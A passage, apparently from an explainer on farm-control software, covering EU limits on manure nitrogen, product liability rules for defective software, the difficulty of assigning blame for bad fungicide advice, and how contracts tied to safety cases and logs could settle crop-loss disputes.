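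Other laws limit what a farm may apply, whether a person or software chose the dose. For example, the EU's Nitrates Directive generally caps nitrogen from manure at 170 kg per hectare a year in areas where the water is vulnerable to nitrate pollution. Such a rule binds the farm and doesn't require the vendor to test the software, but it gives the developer a clear limit to build in.

### Who pays for a lost crop?

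The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. For example, a worker injured by a faulty CO2 controller could claim. The directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so a commercial grower could not claim for lettuces that froze because of faulty software, though a hobby grower might be able to.

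The commercial grower has to rely on the contract with the vendor and on national law. Gardezi and colleagues describe how difficult this can be. In one of their examples, software recommends when and how much fungicide to spray. If residue remains on the harvested produce, a farmer who followed the advice may find no single organisation to hold responsible. Different companies may have supplied the sensors, the model and the equipment, and contracts often don't say which one is responsible for an error.

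A safety case could make such a dispute easier to resolve if the contract refers to it. The vendor would promise that the limits, sensor checks and fallback work under the stated conditions, and the grower would promise to maintain the sensors and respond to alarms. After a loss, the log would show whether a thermometer failed, the policy set the wrong target temperature or someone overrode the policy. The contract would also need to specify who bears the loss if everything worked as promised and the crop still did badly, because it may take years to tell whether the policy was at fault.
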